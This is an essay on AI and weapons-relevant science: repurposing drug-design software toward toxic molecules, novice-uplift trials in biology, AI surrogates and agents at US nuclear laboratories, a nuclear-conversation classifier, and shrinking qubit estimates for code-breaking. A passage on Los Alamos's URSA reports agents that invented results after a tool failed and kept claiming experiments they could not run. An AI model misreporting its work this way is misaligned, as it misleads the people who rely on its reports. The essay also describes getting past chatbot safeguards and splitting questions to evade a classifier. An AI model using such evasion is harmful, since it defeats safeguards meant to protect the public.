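In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, was invited to tell a Swiss arms-control conference how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists later wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us", as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

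The company's program, MegaSyn, generates candidate molecules and gives each one a score. In simplified form, the score for a possible drug is

score = predicted activity against the disease − predicted toxicity

and the program works its way towards molecules that score well. For the conference, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward. They aimed the search at molecules resembling a well-known nerve agent, without entering the agent's exact structure. The program ran for less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and produced 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent itself, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. The company had previously used the same software to design drugs that act on the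 same target in the body as the nerve agent, so the work felt much like an ordinary day at the office.

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published a short account of the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They had stopped once they had the list, without narrowing it down by computer, and nobody made any of the molecules. The toxicity figures are therefore predictions, and probably too high, because a search that keeps the highest scores from a huge number of candidates tends to keep molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but left open whether any particular new structure is toxic.

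Critics replied that a lack of ideas had never been the obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that those programmes showed "time and again" that what is possible in theory may not work in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. Both points seem to apply to close variants of known agents as well as to new molecules, since someone still has to make the substance, survive making it, and deliver it. Urbina and his co-authors had a partial answer in the many companies that will make a molecule to order, a trade they described as poorly regulated. If so, a buyer could pay a company to make the molecule instead of learning how, but would still need to get the order past the company's chemists.

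The authors briefed the White House science office and proposed that developers provide such models through an online interface, check users' credentials before granting access, and set up a hotline for reporting misuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to a weapon.

### Specialised tools and general chatbots

MegaSyn is a specialised tool, and biology has many such tools. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes biological AI tools as models for tasks such as predicting a protein's structure or designing a new molecule. They typically learn from biological data, such as gene sequences. A general language model learns mostly from text, and it can explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Specialised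 tools are most useful to scientists who know what to ask for and can test the answer, while a general language model can also help somebody who doesn't know where to start.

Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who used a specialised biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues also caution that AI-generated protein designs often fail in the laboratory, so researchers have to make and test a batch to find one that works.

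A survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards against misuse. Another survey, cited by Bengio and colleagues, rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both open source and rated high for potential misuse.

Some developers withhold code or details of their methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly to limit misuse. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which AISI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests how well this works. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, received a limited description of a published tool, some training resources, and fixed amounts of time and computing power. They came close to the original performance of one protein-design tool and matched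 or beat the published results for a molecule generator. No attempt clearly succeeded on the hardest tool. Giving the agents the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly on one tool and made no consistent difference on the others.

The agents may have partly remembered the tools from their training, and an outsider would have to find the training resources that the testers supplied. But the result weakens the case for keeping code secret. GCHQ kept its lead in public-key cryptography for a few years because few outsiders were working on the problem, and coding agents greatly increase the number of people who can try to rebuild a biological tool. Controlling the training data might work better, and *ReproBAIT* recommends looking into it.

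The two kinds of system are also becoming less distinct. Language-model agents can now run specialised tools for users who do not know how those tools work. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps novices.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about chatbots and biological weapons concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and find hard to write down. A beginner with correct laboratory instructions may still contaminate the cells or fail to notice that they look unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, counts this lack of hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, and many people find that barrier reassuring.

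In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle small volumes of liquid and keep equipment sterile in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement of this last kind is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it.

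Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn the basics, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer living systems. Most of those people had teachers, equipment and classmates, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The more important disagreement is over whether the simplest route needs only basic skills. That is very hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous.

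A narrower version of the argument is easier to test. If a lack of tacit skill stops novices, good written advice should help them a lot with tasks on a computer but only a little with laboratory work.

### What AI adds on a screen

AI helps a lot with tasks done on a screen. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions from specialists about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists answering within their own fields got 22.1 per cent right.

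The format exaggerates that gap. Getting a question right means picking out every true statement from a list of between four and ten. If a question has six statements and each judgement is independent, someone who is right about 78 per cent of single statements will get about 22 per cent of questions fully right, and someone who is right about 87 per cent will get about 44 per cent. So the model may have known somewhat more than the virologists, not twice as much. Bengio and colleagues report that the model, OpenAI's o3, still beat 94 per cent of the experts.

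Those scores compare experts with a model working alone, so they don't measure uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading chatbots with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

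The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them answered most of the written questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so they might have outscored the novices who used AI if they had been given more time or chatbots of their own. Even so, the difference between the two groups of novices is too large to dismiss. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little trouble getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

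The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Either the novices asked the wrong questions, or they got good answers and rejected them.

### The trial with 153 novices

Earlier studies of practical laboratory work had about ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

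Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, and after that they were taught only safety. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three stand in for the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

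Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. Chatbots made no detectable difference, but with only nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting one. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

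Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4 per cent with chatbots. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because success was much rarer than either group expected, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent.

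The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in success at growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and passed it among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). People with chatbots also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the chatbot group completed 21 of them.

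After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but I'd still take it as the best single estimate for mid-2025 models. The estimate is far below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done on a screen.

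Some of the participants' habits help explain the gap. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, the people with chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more confident that chatbots would have helped.

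Even a participant who finished every step would have been far from making a weapon. The organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and set the steps as separate exercises, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The trial at first seemed to support the tacit-knowledge barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that much of the failure had happened before any hands-on lab work began.

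The DNA-joining task begins with a choice that needs no manual skill. Participants have to work out which pieces from a supplied collection fit together and how to join them. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used those. According to the reanalysis, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, only 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

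Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, or about 21 per cent. But only the 29 who chose correctly were in a position to succeed, and 41 per cent of them managed the practical part. That is a high rate for beginners with no teacher, and it suggests that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, so 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general.

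The wrong choices often came from the chatbots' advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better, which is where novices need help. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because its participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. But nobody has published a repeat of the trial with current models, and novices who get better advice on one step may simply fail at the next.

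Developers have begun to test whether a model can do more of the work itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported a real automated laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment on DNA and run the instruments. A user of such a laboratory needs much less skill, but the staff need the tacit knowledge instead. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns.

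Trained specialists may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that AI will help specialists work faster and troubleshoot, and they already have the skill that novices lack. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used the company's Claude models for worrying biological research. Five cases that one company chose to report can't show how common such use is. No one has run a trial with experts comparable to the one with 153 novices.

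### Why code-breaking is different

AI can produce ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. Cells take days to grow, and participants in the Boston trial who had joined two pieces of DNA sent the product away for sequencing and waited up to a day for the result. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up science very unevenly for this reason, with the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the result.

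In cryptanalysis, someone with an idea for an attack can often test it on a small version of the cipher within seconds, and an AI system can test thousands of variations overnight. Quantum attacks are an exception, since researchers still have to judge them by proofs and estimates of the computing resources they would need. An attack that runs on ordinary computers needs no supplier, so no company can screen for suspicious orders the way DNA companies can.

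The danger from AI is harder to measure for biological weapons than for cryptanalysis. A realistic study of AI help with biological weapons could break national laws or the treaty that bans them, so researchers substitute harmless tasks and then argue about how closely those tasks resemble weapons work. A cryptographer can generate a key pair, give an AI system the public key and test whether it recovers the private key, without harming anyone. This test gives a much clearer result, but if the system succeeds, the cryptographer has to keep a working attack secret.

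## AI simulation in fusion and nuclear weapons laboratories, 2018 to 2026

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons, the most direct way to test them, in 1992. Since then, scientists at its weapons laboratories have had to judge warheads by other means, mainly computer simulation. Since about 2018 they have used AI to make their simulations faster, mostly in published research on fusion energy.

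### Shared codes, machines and staff

As a warhead sits in storage, its plutonium ages and its other materials deteriorate, and engineers sometimes have to replace parts that nobody makes any more. Until 1992 the US government could explode a warhead underground to see whether the design still worked. It now relies on what officials call stockpile stewardship, which combines inspections, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and computer codes that designers check against the records of old tests.

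The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does some of those experiments. Its 192 laser beams heat a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, filling it with X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. Energy researchers hope to build power stations that work this way. Weapons scientists want the experiments because the fuel briefly reaches conditions otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions.

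Simulations of fusion capsules and warheads both depend on radiation-hydrodynamics codes, programs that calculate how very hot, dense material flows and how radiation carries energy through it. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, a set of Livermore slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), lists stockpile stewardship first among the uses of laser fusion, ahead of energy and basic science.

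The two fields also share computers. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the fusion team ran its AI models on the laboratory's flagship Sierra, its unclassified companion Lassen, and Trinity at Los Alamos, among others. The laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* describes a later fusion project meant mainly for El Capitan, a supercomputer owned by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. A method that works on fusion capsules can therefore reach weapons designers within the same laboratory.

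### How a surrogate model saves time

Suppose a team wants to find the best thickness for each of the five layers of a fusion capsule. One run of its code takes two hours on one node of a supercomputer, and the team has 500 nodes. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The team first runs the slow code on 3,000 designs spread over the range of possible thicknesses. It then trains the surrogate model, a neural network that takes the five thicknesses as inputs and predicts the energy released. The team uses this model to score a million designs, at a thousandth of a second each, and then runs the slow code on the 100 best-scoring designs.

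| Step | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the slow code | 3,000 designs | 12 hours |
| Train the network | 1 network | 2 hours |
| Search with the network | 1,000,000 designs | 17 minutes |
| Check the best with the slow code | 100 designs | 2 hours |
| **Total with the surrogate** | | **about 16 hours** |
| **Slow code alone** | 1,000,000 designs | **4,000 hours, or 167 days** |

The network evaluates a single design about seven million times as fast as the code. But the team finishes only about 245 times sooner, because it still spends most of its time running the code. The network would have saved no time if the team had needed to evaluate only 3,000 designs.

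The final check catches designs that the network overrated, as the drug company's model probably overrated toxicity in 2022. It misses good designs that the network underrated, and it can't detect errors in the code itself.

Real surrogates can be faster still. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes one that imitates a five-minute calculation in about two microseconds, 150 million times as fast. Training it on about 3,000 runs took an hour on four processors. Larger problems need more runs. Kustowski and colleagues give about 30,000 as standard for a capsule model with eight inputs. Even that is thin coverage, because a regular grid of 30,000 runs would include fewer than four values of each input.

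A surrogate trained only on simulations inherits their errors. In *Deep learning for physics*, a 2018 conference abstract, Spears described Livermore's approach to this problem, which was to train the network first on simulations, so that it learns the theory in the code, and then correct it with results from real experiments.

### The forecast for the 2022 ignition shot

Physicists proposed laser fusion in 1972, and for decades the goal was ignition, defined here as getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivers. In August 2021 a NIF shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70 per cent of the laser energy. When the laboratory repeated the shot with the same design, the results varied widely.

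Much of the variation came from flaws that are hard to observe, such as a slightly lopsided implosion or capsule material that mixes into the fuel. Kustowski and colleagues inferred these flaws from the measurements. For each past shot, a statistical program searched for combinations of flaws that would reproduce the instrument readings. This takes about a million trials, far too many for the slow code, so the team used a surrogate trained on some 30,000 runs. They then pooled the results to learn how NIF shots tend to go wrong, and how often.

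The team then had to apply those typical flaws to a new design. It might have only two weeks' notice before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 runs, so it ran the code a few dozen times on the new design and adjusted the existing network to fit. This method is called transfer learning.

For the shot of 5 December 2022, engineers raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules, and designers led by Annie Kritcher used conventional simulations to choose a thicker capsule wall. AI was used to estimate how well the design would withstand ordinary flaws, not to propose either change. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the team gave senior managers its forecast a few days before the shot. The forecast put the chance of ignition at 50.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. The shot released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times the energy the laser delivered.

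Later accounts give different probabilities of ignition. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the old one. The full paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 70 per cent for the December shot. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives 74 per cent, and attributes a rise from 50 to 70 per cent to later changes in the model's physics. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* quotes Livermore's director, Kim Budil, as saying shortly after the shot that there had been a "better than 50% chance". The forecast made before the shot therefore seems to have been about 50 per cent, since the higher figure comes from a model that its builders revised after they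 knew the result.

One successful shot favours a model that gave a 74 per cent chance of success over one that gave 50 per cent by only about three to two. The forecast of the energy released was a harder test. The team had expected two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot produced 2.3 times that record. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the stronger laser also fitted their predictions.

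The method is probably most useful for choosing which design to test next, because NIF fires only about ten full-scale fusion shots a year. The team compared three untested designs and estimated their chances of ignition at 74, 83 and 93 per cent. Its slides list stockpile stewardship among the possible uses for the same kind of optimisation.

### Language models that run the codes

Surrogates speed up the calculation, but a specialist still has to set up the runs, notice which ones failed and decide what to try next. In 2025 the weapons laboratories described two systems in which language-model agents do much of this work on fusion problems.

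Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025), in *URSA*, had a set of agents from Los Alamos design a capsule for NIF. The agents used OpenAI's reasoning models and could call a simplified, one-dimensional fusion code. They found near-best designs in fewer than ten runs of the code, while Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method that uses each run to decide where to look next, needed at least 47. However, the agents' instructions included a published paper on similar capsules and a target to aim for, whereas the standard method began with designs scattered across the range. A human designer would read the paper too, so the result is better evidence of the value of using the literature than of how well the agents reason.

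When the link to the fusion code broke in an earlier trial, an agent noted that it couldn't run the code, then reported a successful optimisation anyway, with an invented results curve and best design. In a separate project on metal alloys, the agents claimed to have made and tested samples, and kept claiming it after the researchers had told them, more and more insistently, that they could do neither.

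Shachar and colleagues built the other system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, at Livermore with partners from Los Alamos and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory. A user states a goal in ordinary English, and the agents write the input files, send jobs to the supercomputer, train a surrogate on the results, examine its plots and choose the next designs. In one demonstration they ran nine rounds of 20 designs, and every design in the ninth passed the calculated threshold for ignition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that a team from the three laboratories uses the system to launch simulations on El Capitan or another machine, Tuolumne. NNSA's simulation programme partly funded the research.

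All of this ignition was simulated. Shachar and colleagues accept that a conventional optimiser would also have solved their problem, and that designing real experiments would take further work to match the simulations to measurements.

The agents' printed plan also contains a mistake that a beginner would probably miss. It describes the first 20 designs as a Latin hypercube sample, a method that divides the range of each thickness into 20 intervals, takes one value from each and shuffles the values. But all five thicknesses rise together through the first ten designs listed, so whole ranges of combinations, such as a thick outer layer around a thin inner one, get little coverage. One thickness also has two values in one interval and none in the next. The later rounds seem to have made up for this, but anyone who relied on the plan's description would have believed the designs were well spread.

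### Venado and the Genesis Mission

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network that year, and by late August it was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The move presumably lets researchers use the model with restricted data, which they cannot enter into a public chatbot.

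The laboratory listed plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among the planned uses. The head of NNSA at the time mentioned analysing measurements and improving the design of experiments and the running of facilities. These are plausible uses for a language model, but the announcement contains no figures for time saved or errors made. In July 2026, NNSA presented plans for two more computers at Los Alamos, named Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

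Venado is part of a much larger effort. In November 2025 the White House ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission covers both civilian and military science, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists its fields as energy, basic science and national security. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy and nuclear fuel, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), which puts the cost of the whole mission at $5 billion.

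By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, said in early December that AI agents were already in use across the national laboratories and that a wider network would follow. Gil has also denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for the mission. The number of projects and agents doesn't show whether science has sped up, and there is no agreed unit of scientific productivity with which to measure a doubling.

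The clearest weapons-related product so far is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June as part of Genesis. The agency credits AI, supercomputing and 3D printing together with getting it from design to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI. But Aires Tide shows that the weapons side of the Energy Department is using a programme the government presents mainly as a boost to science.

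### Who gains from faster simulation

One worry about this work is that AI will reduce the skill a country needs to design nuclear weapons. Physicists spend years learning to set up radiation-hydrodynamics codes and to recognise a wrong answer. If agents can do both, a government could manage with a smaller and less experienced team. Shachar and colleagues suggest that people could use their system's plain-language interface to teach newcomers to design fusion capsules. Los Alamos has released URSA's software publicly, but Livermore has not released the data or software behind its system.

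The usual reply is that a would-be nuclear state faces bigger obstacles than a lack of skill with simulation codes. It lacks fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), records of nuclear tests to check its calculations against, and the weapons codes that established nuclear states keep secret. On this view, AI mostly helps countries that already have all three.

Of these obstacles, the shortage of material is the most serious for a country or group building its first bomb. Even for the Soviet project, which had extensive stolen information, the main difficulty was getting uranium. A crude bomb also requires little simulation. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that type, and South Africa later built six weapons without a confirmed test. Faster simulation codes would have saved little time in either programme.

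A lack of test data matters more for advanced warheads. Livermore had some of the world's best fusion codes and fastest computers, but it still needed measurements from earlier shots to forecast ignition credibly. Weapons designers also need test data to check their codes. The United States has data from more than a thousand nuclear tests. A country with no tests could build a very fast surrogate of a code but would have little reason to trust the code itself. AI agents make this problem worse if they invent results, because a team without experience or data would struggle to notice.

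Secrecy about simulation codes looks like the weakest of the three barriers. Coding agents have already rebuilt some published biological tools from short descriptions, and fusion researchers openly use codes of the same general kind as those used in weapons laboratories. Rebuilding a classified code would be harder, because much of its value comes from decades of corrections based on tests. But a government that relied only on keeping its software secret would be taking a growing risk.

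India, Pakistan and North Korea are the hardest cases to judge. They have fissile material but have each carried out only a few tests. Better simulation might give them enough confidence to field new designs without a test that other countries would detect, though having little test data limits how far they could trust the results. Any evidence on this is likely to be secret.

For now, the scarcity of fissile material seems to keep newcomers from building nuclear weapons, and the documented gains from AI are going to the laboratories of an established nuclear power. The conclusion about newcomers would need revising if AI made enrichment much cheaper or easier to hide.

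### A filter for nuclear questions

AI companies can't easily check what their models can reveal about nuclear weapons. Most of their staff aren't allowed to see restricted data, so they can't tell whether a chatbot's answer about weapons is harmless, wrong or secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff can judge such answers. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure setting.

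In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into worrying and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the aim is to distinguish scientists asking about reactors from spies seeking weapons secrets. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier. Neither side could share real examples, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. They tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop.

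The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. It follows that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, so the test probably included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still flag none of the 80 about one time in five.

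Such an error rate would matter a great deal in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is a student, an engineer or somebody following the news. If 100 conversations in a million were dangerous, a classifier that caught 94.8 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 20,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic deployed it. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

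Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clearer than real conversations, which often fall into grey areas. A careful user could also split a dangerous question into parts that each look like ordinary physics, and the published test results don't show how well the classifier detects this. At launch, the classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other companies, but a classifier on a company's servers can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so those models would need a different safeguard.

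## AI in quantum computing and the falling cost of code-breaking, 2019 to 2026

Like a nuclear weapon, a code-breaking quantum computer needs something physical that is hard to get, in this case reliable physical qubits. When one can be built depends on how many of these qubits engineers can run together, which is rising, and how many Shor's algorithm needs, which has fallen a long way since 2019 as theorists keep finding ways to use fewer. AI now helps with both the engineering and the theory.

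Quantum hardware is still small. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, according to *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026). Neutral-atom machines, which use lasers to hold single atoms as qubits, have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms. A Caltech laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms but has not yet used them for computation.

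In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers to judge progress in quantum computing by how often an operation on two qubits fails, which is now about one time in a thousand on the best machines. Sceptics often ask instead when a quantum computer will use Shor's algorithm to factor even a number like 35. Aaronson compares this to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He expects quantum computers to factor no impressive numbers until error correction works, and the numbers to grow quickly after that.

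### How the estimates fell

A code-breaking quantum computer would use most of its qubits to correct errors. In the surface code, the standard error-correction method, physical qubits sit in a square grid and interact only with their neighbours. The computer repeatedly checks small groups of qubits for consistency without disturbing the data, and the pattern of failed checks shows where errors have probably occurred. The code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the data without being detected. A larger grid has a larger distance but requires more physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, count 2(*d* + 1)² physical qubits for one logical (error-corrected) qubit of distance *d*, which is 1,352 at distance 25.

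Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048) in eight hours. A comparable estimate from 2012 was a billion qubits and just over a day. The reduction came largely from more efficient arithmetic. Nearly all the work in Shor's algorithm is a long chain of multiplications, and the new design replaced groups of them with lookups in small precomputed tables. It also split long additions into pieces that could run at the same time.

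Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut the requirement to under a million qubits without assuming better hardware. The main idea came from three French cryptographers, who had found how to avoid holding whole 2,048-bit numbers in quantum memory. The remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 identify any whole number below 105, and a computer can likewise multiply large numbers by working on one small remainder at a time. One set of divisors that Gidney tried contains 25,000 primes of 22 bits each. The French method needed about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 design but nearly a thousand times as many Toffoli gates. Gidney removed more than 99 per cent of those gates, packed idle logical qubits more tightly, and used a more compact way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. The run time rose from eight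 hours in the 2019 design to just under a week.

In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (March 2026), Cain, Xu and colleagues also changed the machine, using atoms as qubits. Superconducting qubits are fast but fixed in place, whereas lasers can move atoms during a calculation (Quanta Magazine, 2026), so each atom can take part in error checks with distant ones. This allows the use of quantum LDPC codes, a family of error-correcting codes that store many logical qubits in one shared block. The largest block in the design holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, or fewer than four atoms per logical qubit, not counting the extra atoms that carry out the checks.

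The figure of 10,000 is for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, not an RSA key. It relies on Google's estimate, published the same day, of the logical circuit needed. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) gives Google's figures as at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates.

Using so few atoms makes the computation slow. In a slightly larger version with 11,961 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about 250 rounds of error checks. At a millisecond per round, that is a quarter of a second per gate, so 90 million gates in sequence take 264 days. The smallest version would take about three years.

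In October 2026, Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits", published another estimate. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens, which leaves the error-correcting code with much less to correct. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 of these qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Main hardware assumptions | Physical qubits | Run time | Qubit-days |
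|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting; 0.1% errors; a check every microsecond | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Same as 2019 | Under 1 million | Under 1 week | Under 7 million |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest | 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms; errors just under 0.1%; a check every millisecond | About 10,000 | About 3 years | About 11 million |
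| Cain and colleagues, fast | 256-bit elliptic curve | As above, plus many logical operations at once | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, fast | RSA-2048 | As above | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
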